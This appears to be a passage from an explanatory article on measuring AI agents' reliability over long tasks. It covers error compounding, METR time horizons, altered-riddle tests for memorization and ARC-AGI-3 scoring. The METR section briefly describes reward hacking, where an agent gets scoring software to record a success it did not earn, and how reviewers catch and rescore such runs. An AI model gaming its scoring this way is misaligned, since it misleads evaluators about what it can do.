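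Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of tasks models complete can therefore keep growing exponentially while their gains on short tests shrink.

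The formula does not fit an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes. In the hotel example, the coding agent made a wrong edit, but a failed test led it to the real cause. The error changed what the agent did next without ruining the task, so the steps were not independent. Suppose tests catch 90% of an agent's errors and the agent repairs every error they catch. If it errs on 1% of its steps, only 0.1% of the steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Dependence between steps can also do harm, since an agent that misreads a file at the start may get every later edit wrong. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be repaired even if a test catches them.

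### Following a plan for many turns

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models both the plan and the facts. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the main experiment it had to answer without writing out any working.

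All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would do as well. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This could have been due to the growing length of the context or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost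 perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Leaving their earlier chains of thought out of the context may also have helped, since deleting earlier history reduced the effect in ordinary models too. Prompting models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

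Adding numbers is much simpler than most of the work agents do, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the household game ALFWorld. Clearing old mistakes from the context should therefore help some agents, provided the harness keeps a record of what failed.

### A million moves without a mistake

A more drastic remedy is to give the model no history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made every move correctly in the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier reasoning models had solved the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks.

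Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. For each move, the software sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

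$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At 99.9% accuracy per call, a system that accepted the first answer each time would almost never complete a million moves. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three, which the researchers used, raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs little more than twice as many calls.

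Splitting the task into single moves makes the voting practical. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same accuracy, only about one call in 22,000 would get them all right, and the software would almost never find two matching correct answers. This probably explains why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting when their models had many additions to do in one turn, since the vote would have been on the final total rather than on each addition.

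Voting also relies on mistakes varying between samples, because extra votes only confirm an error that the model makes every time. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both. But in the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten once a response passed roughly 700 tokens, often because the model had become confused and repeated itself. Even with these answers discarded, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

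The run shows that software can build a very long, reliable process from a model that makes mistakes. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Fixed code required one move from every call, which makes MAKER a workflow by the test described earlier. A bug fix would be hard to split this way, because nobody knows the steps in advance and two good edits rarely match word for word. An isolated call also cannot detect an earlier mistake it never sees. *LEAD* (2026), which tests isolated steps on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck".

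### METR's time horizon

Steps are a poor unit for measuring work, because one tool call may list a folder and the next may write a whole program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) justifies the focus on length by observing that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

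METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates, mostly from experts.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
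3. Reviewers look for successes that the agent obtained by cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The third step deals with reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring software to record a success without doing the task as intended. This could lengthen the agent's measured horizon. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to rescore them. METR's description of the method omits the number of successes it rejected, so readers cannot tell from it how much the rescoring lowers each estimate.

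### Converting between 50% and 80%

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length, the chance of success on a task of length t is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Setting P to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so the 80% horizon is

$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

An August 2025 forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.48 times the second, so β = ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.815. With this β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task 26% of the time, and it puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort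 the result.

If GPT-5 had a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a person, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The measured horizon was shorter, partly because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that repeated attempts will eventually solve every task of that length.

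Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) notes that a model can get better at tasks it usually fails and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The improvement flattens the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on shorter tasks.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people. Separate short tasks don't add up to a long one, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

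### The latest estimates

AI agents' time horizons have grown faster than METR's test suite. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with an enlarged set of 228 tasks, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The revision also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

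Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Estimates for the strongest models are therefore very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

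METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

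The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only successful times leaves out the people who found the task hardest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

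Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon can represent a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

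Horizons appear to be much shorter on companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for matching models on METR's scale. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap undermines METR's measurements less than Naam's title implies, because Naam inferred the METR figures from a separate capability index. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human times also reflect people new to the project. An engineer who already knew the code would finish sooner, so the same job would count as a shorter task. To learn what an agent can do for it, a company should measure success on its own work, using its own staff's times.

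### Without a chain of thought

METR's agents can write out their reasoning, run programs and read the results. Models manage far less when they must answer immediately. In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many dictionary words models could process in a single turn, adding up the words' values with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the ordinary models tested could handle more than six words, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, could handle more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

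A model that must answer immediately cannot write down subtotals, so it has to do all the additions in the computation that produces a few tokens. Sinha and colleagues note that the additions could in theory be done in parallel, so the limit could be even tighter on tasks where each step needs the result of the one before.

An evaluator could also express this limit in human minutes by timing people on questions that the model must answer immediately. The result would not be directly comparable with METR's time horizon, even for the same model, because the tasks differ. Questions for immediate answers must be self-contained and have short solutions, whereas METR's suite is mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that agents work through over many steps. An agent forbidden to reason in prose could still rely on its code and tool results for intermediate steps. Running the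 same tasks with and without a chain of thought, as Gekhman and colleagues did with factual questions, would show how much the chain of thought contributes.

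## Testing for recall by altering familiar problems

When a model solves a well-known problem, it may have worked out the answer or recalled it from training, and the answer looks the same either way. Researchers try to distinguish the two by keeping the problem's familiar appearance but changing what it requires. A model that still gives the famous answer has probably matched a pattern. The disguised planning problems described earlier instead keep the rules and change the names.

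### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Famous riddles and textbook exercises appear all over the web, usually with solutions, and published test sets end up there too. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) suggests that leaked test sets may explain why some models do well on standard benchmarks but make mistakes on simple problems.

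A high score on published questions therefore can't show whether a model reasoned. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases. Even if a problem is found in the training data, the model might also be able to solve it by reasoning. Altering the problem avoids these difficulties, because the tester only needs to know that the original is famous.

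*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) applied both kinds of change to probability puzzles. Models were almost perfect on most of the classic puzzles, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the story changed and the mathematics stayed the same. The paper also kept the story of the Monty Hall problem but changed the correct answer. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

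### The cowboy in three versions

A riddle about a cowboy shows what each kind of change can reveal. The last version in the table is an invented example.

| Version | Question | Recalled answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible? | The horse is called Sunday | The same |
| Altered | A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Monday. How is this possible? | The horse is called Sunday | Monday is the next day |
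| Altered and reworded | A saleswoman checked into a hotel on Sunday, stayed one night and left on Monday. How is this possible? | None | Monday is the next day |

Success on the original riddle does not show whether a model reasoned or recalled the answer. If the model fails the altered version but passes the reworded one, the altered version's resemblance to the riddle probably caused the failure, since both versions require the same step. If it fails both, the cause may be the question "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining.

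### "The Riddle Riddle"

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used the first two versions of the cowboy riddle and 29 similar pairs. They took the genuine riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Each of nine models answered all 60 questions ten times. The researchers prompted the models to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

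The models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on genuine ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% assumed a trick that was no longer there.

To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

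| Model | Riddles completed almost verbatim | Right on genuine riddles | Right on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
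| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that completed more riddles tended to solve more of the genuine ones. The researchers also compared individual riddles, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. When a model's completion was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This is the study's best evidence of recall, because an easy original would not by itself make the altered version harder.

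But a model that has memorized a riddle need not repeat its answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles, yet Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. The models as a group looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to genuine riddles but in 49.7% of their answers to altered ones. For people, the share fell from 63.3% to 11.6%. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models do not evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick, but their figures support a weaker claim, that most of these models evaluated it unreliably.

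The most serious limitation is that no model used extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues disabled it for Qwen because its long answers kept timing out, and they report that the other models didn't use it either. The one-sentence explanation left little room for reasoning in the answer itself, so the 50.7% comes from models that answered almost at once. No one seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with reasoning on.

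### Famous puzzles made trivial

The closest substitute is an earlier experiment that included reasoning models. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. The edited version starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them end up maroon.

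OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the original puzzles and 74.2% of the trivial versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. Reasoning models did better than most non-reasoning models, but every model was less accurate on the trivial versions.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also reworded the trivial version so that it no longer resembled the original. In one puzzle, chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

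| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better after the rewording, so resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. o3 improved by only about three puzzles and showed no drop from the originals. The other models still did worse on the reworded versions than on the originals, although the reworded versions were supposed to be obvious. Memorization may have raised their scores on the originals, or some of the edited questions may have been less clear than intended.

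The o3 scores on the two sets are inconsistent. To get both scores, o3 would have had to solve about 38 puzzles outside the smaller set, but there are only 33, so the grading or the answers must have differed. Comparisons within each set are safer than comparisons between them.

A model can also rely on recall and still give the correct final answer. On the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it reused the argument from the original. It calculated that the usual obstacle was absent and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon, without finding the meetings that would make this happen. Malek and colleagues found material wrongly carried over from the original in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and six of those 38 reached the right answer.

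Nezhurina et al. likewise found that reasoning models performed clearly better than ordinary ones, but that their performance still varied a lot between versions of a simple problem with the same structure and difficulty. Extended reasoning therefore reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them, at least in models of that generation.

### Counterfactual tasks and GSM-Symbolic

Wu and colleagues tested the same idea in 2023 with counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change one of its assumptions. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where a carry is worth nine instead of ten. GPT-4 was far better at addition in base 10 than in base 9, and models showed similar gaps on other kinds of tasks. They still did better than chance on many of the changed tasks, so recall alone does not explain their performance. Later models' scores have dropped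 much less on a similar test, the disguised planning problems.

GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, turned school math problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. In its most famous result, adding a clause meant to be irrelevant lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. Many writers cited this as proof that models match patterns.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, casts doubt on that interpretation. Apple had not released the questions with the added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. In one rejected clause, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers, not three-pointers, which could reasonably change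 the total. In an accepted clause, some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls.

On the accepted questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two percentage points, and none of these losses was statistically significant. The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared, so the difference cannot be due to better models and is probably due to ambiguous questions.

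However, a language model did the filtering and may have removed the clauses that confuse language models. This objection is less worrying because when Claude Opus did the checking instead, it kept 36% of the questions rather than 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Nobody can check Apple's own questions until Apple releases them, and without that check the drop to 63% is poor evidence of pattern matching.

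### "Humanity's First Exam"

A model can also solve one version of an easy problem and fail the next for reasons unrelated to recall. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models, including some of the newest, answer elementary questions. Their test has 544 questions, made up of 136 originals and three variants of each, with changes to details such as names or layout. The models tried each question six times without tools.

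If c of n attempts at a question are right, the estimated chance that k attempts would all be right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the counterpart of pass@k, which requires only one success. Kelly and colleagues set k at 4 and multiplied the results for the four questions in a family, which estimates the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The measure is very strict. A model that gets three questions right on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six has answered 23 of 24 attempts correctly, but its score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

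The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the family measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try but only 63.0% on the family measure.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. They base this on almost every model solving every family at least once, but a model needed only one right answer in 16 attempts at four different questions to count as solving a family. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that inconsistency caused few of its errors. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of getting it right all four times was 97.5%. Nearly all its errors came from a few questions that it failed every time. Across all the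 models, questions that a model failed every time accounted for about half of the shortfall.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. These failures occurred in less than 1% of all attempts, but most of the questions do not imitate a famous puzzle, so the figure does not measure how often these models would fail an altered riddle. The percentages are approximate because a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes. When a second model classified the errors, the visual share was 72%.

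The way the questions were selected also limits what the scores mean. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar filter to the variants. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were complete, so the filter did not target those models, but it still favoured questions that language models tend to get wrong. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, the pattern was different. Of 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, 261 were solved by all eleven strong models, and only two were missed by nine or more. Questions that people find easy but nearly all models fail appear to be rare unless researchers search for them.

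### Rules for a fair test

People should answer the same questions as the models, under similar conditions. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 original questions that they considered easy, but removed 64 because fewer than three of four people solved them. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Without the human answers, a tester might have attributed the same mistake by a model to a weakness peculiar to language models. People answered only the original questions, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time on those in the final test. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 attempts, so the family scores do not show that models are less reliable than people.

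Each problem needs several variants. In one of the spatial families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in the family produced 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who had written only one of the four would have concluded either that most models lack the skill or that most have it, depending on the question.

The altered problem should be no harder than the original. If the chameleon puzzle started with 13 purple, 16 yellow and 17 maroon, the right answer would again change from no to yes, but the solver would have to notice that one meeting between a yellow and a maroon chameleon leaves 15 purple and 15 yellow. A model that answered no might have recalled the famous answer or missed that step. Starting with 15 purple and 15 yellow removes the need for that step.

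Testers should run each model with reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort if reasoning cannot be turned off. On the mathematical and symbolic families in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% at low effort and 97.5% at high effort. Testing only at low effort would have made too little computation look like a missing ability. On the visual families, its score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so extra reasoning made little difference there.

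Graders should accept every answer that fits the question. The cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday, slept, and left later that day, which solves the original riddle without a horse called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but they also accepted valid alternatives once they saw them. This raised people's score on genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. Some of the researchers' grading is still debatable. For example, they accept only 25 December as the end of Christmas, although many Christians count twelve days.

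It is better to find such alternatives before the main test. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and reworded any that drew an unintended but logically valid answer. They also rewrote 43 open-ended versions to narrow the possible answers, for example by offering three choices. Narrower answers are easier to grade, but the choices can act as a hint, so a tester should report those scores separately from scores for unaided answers.

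## Testing agents in environments with unstated rules

An altered riddle tests for recall only if the original is famous. Testers can also build entirely new problems and leave the solver to work out the rules. The ARC-AGI tests have moved in this direction since 2019, and the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. Its highest scores rose from below 1% to 100% between March and December 2026, but those scores do not all come from the same games or the same kind of harness.

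### Intelligence as learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the measure behind these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or adding practice. He proposed measuring instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two players with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after five million. The first player is far more intelligent by this measure, though a test of their play would give both the same score.

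ARC-AGI-1, released with the paper, consists of puzzles made from coloured grids. A few examples show a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning per puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

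Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until they learned to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, before an early version of o3 reached 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The 2026 winner solved 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

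Unlike a grid puzzle, ARC-AGI-3 does not give the solver all the evidence at once or specify what kind of answer to produce.

### What happens in a game

At each turn the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid in which every cell has one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The official prompt at launch began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but did not explain what winning involved.

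The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses several of its games, including one labelled cd82, which requires all four abilities. The agent can find by pressing keys that one rotates a container and another pours paint. It then has to work out that the container's direction determines where the paint goes, and guess that the goal is to reproduce the picture in the top left. It can plan a sequence of turns and pours only after it has done both. A wrong guess at any of these points may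 not become apparent until many moves later.

### Counting actions

ARC Prize scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If a person needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

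Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20. The ratio is 0.5, and squaring it gives a score of 25%. An agent that took 100 actions would score 1%, but ARC Prize's own tests stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for completing a level in those tests is 4%. The technical report gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, although the formula squares the cap and would allow 132%.

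Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, so an agent that completes the first k levels scores

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + \dots + k}{1 + \dots + n},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \, S_l}{1 + \dots + n}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. An agent that completes four of a game's five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, for that game. The overall score is the average over all games.

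Under these rules, an agent that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7% if each game had five levels, 4.8% with six and 3.6% with seven. A score of 0.5% therefore suggests that a model mostly failed even the introductory levels, or needed far more actions than people did.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Using the official records, OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The human baseline for each level leaves out anyone who failed it, much as METR's human times leave out failed attempts, so on hard levels it reflects the stronger players.

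The score measures only how efficiently an agent uses actions in the game. ARC Prize does not count reasoning, tool calls, computing costs or prior training, so an agent can spend hours simulating moves without lowering its score.

### How the early models failed

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on public games. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. On hidden games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

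Most often, the models identified what an action did but did not infer a general rule from it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that the container rotated and by its sixth that the paint poured, but it never combined the two to reproduce the picture, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to smash bricks, and wasted actions on moves that made sense only in Breakout. Altered riddles expose the same pattern matching, though here a visual resemblance, rather than a single famous answer, led the model to a mistaken theory of the whole game.

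Other runs show that completing a level is weak evidence of understanding it. In a game labelled ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but kept listing alternatives instead of acting on it. The comparison is not quite even. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompted it to describe its reasoning, which may have changed how it played.

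### From below 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize divides its 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, so there is a small risk that their content leaks to the companies. The remaining 55 games are fully private and are for the annual competition. The private games use many mechanics that do not appear in the public ones.

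| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
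| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 98.6% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

OpenAI's July results began with a suspicion about the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but could hardly play these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

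OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises old history. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so each setting's contribution is unclear. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support the diagnosis.

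ARC Prize ran those tests, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

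The two headline figures for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The difference between the harnesses was 36 points when both used maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, from 17.5% to 98.0%. Oddly, Astra still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning turned off, when there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. If so, most of the gain at that setting must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

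ARC Prize published its results for the year on December 4. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the Standard harness, 81.2%.

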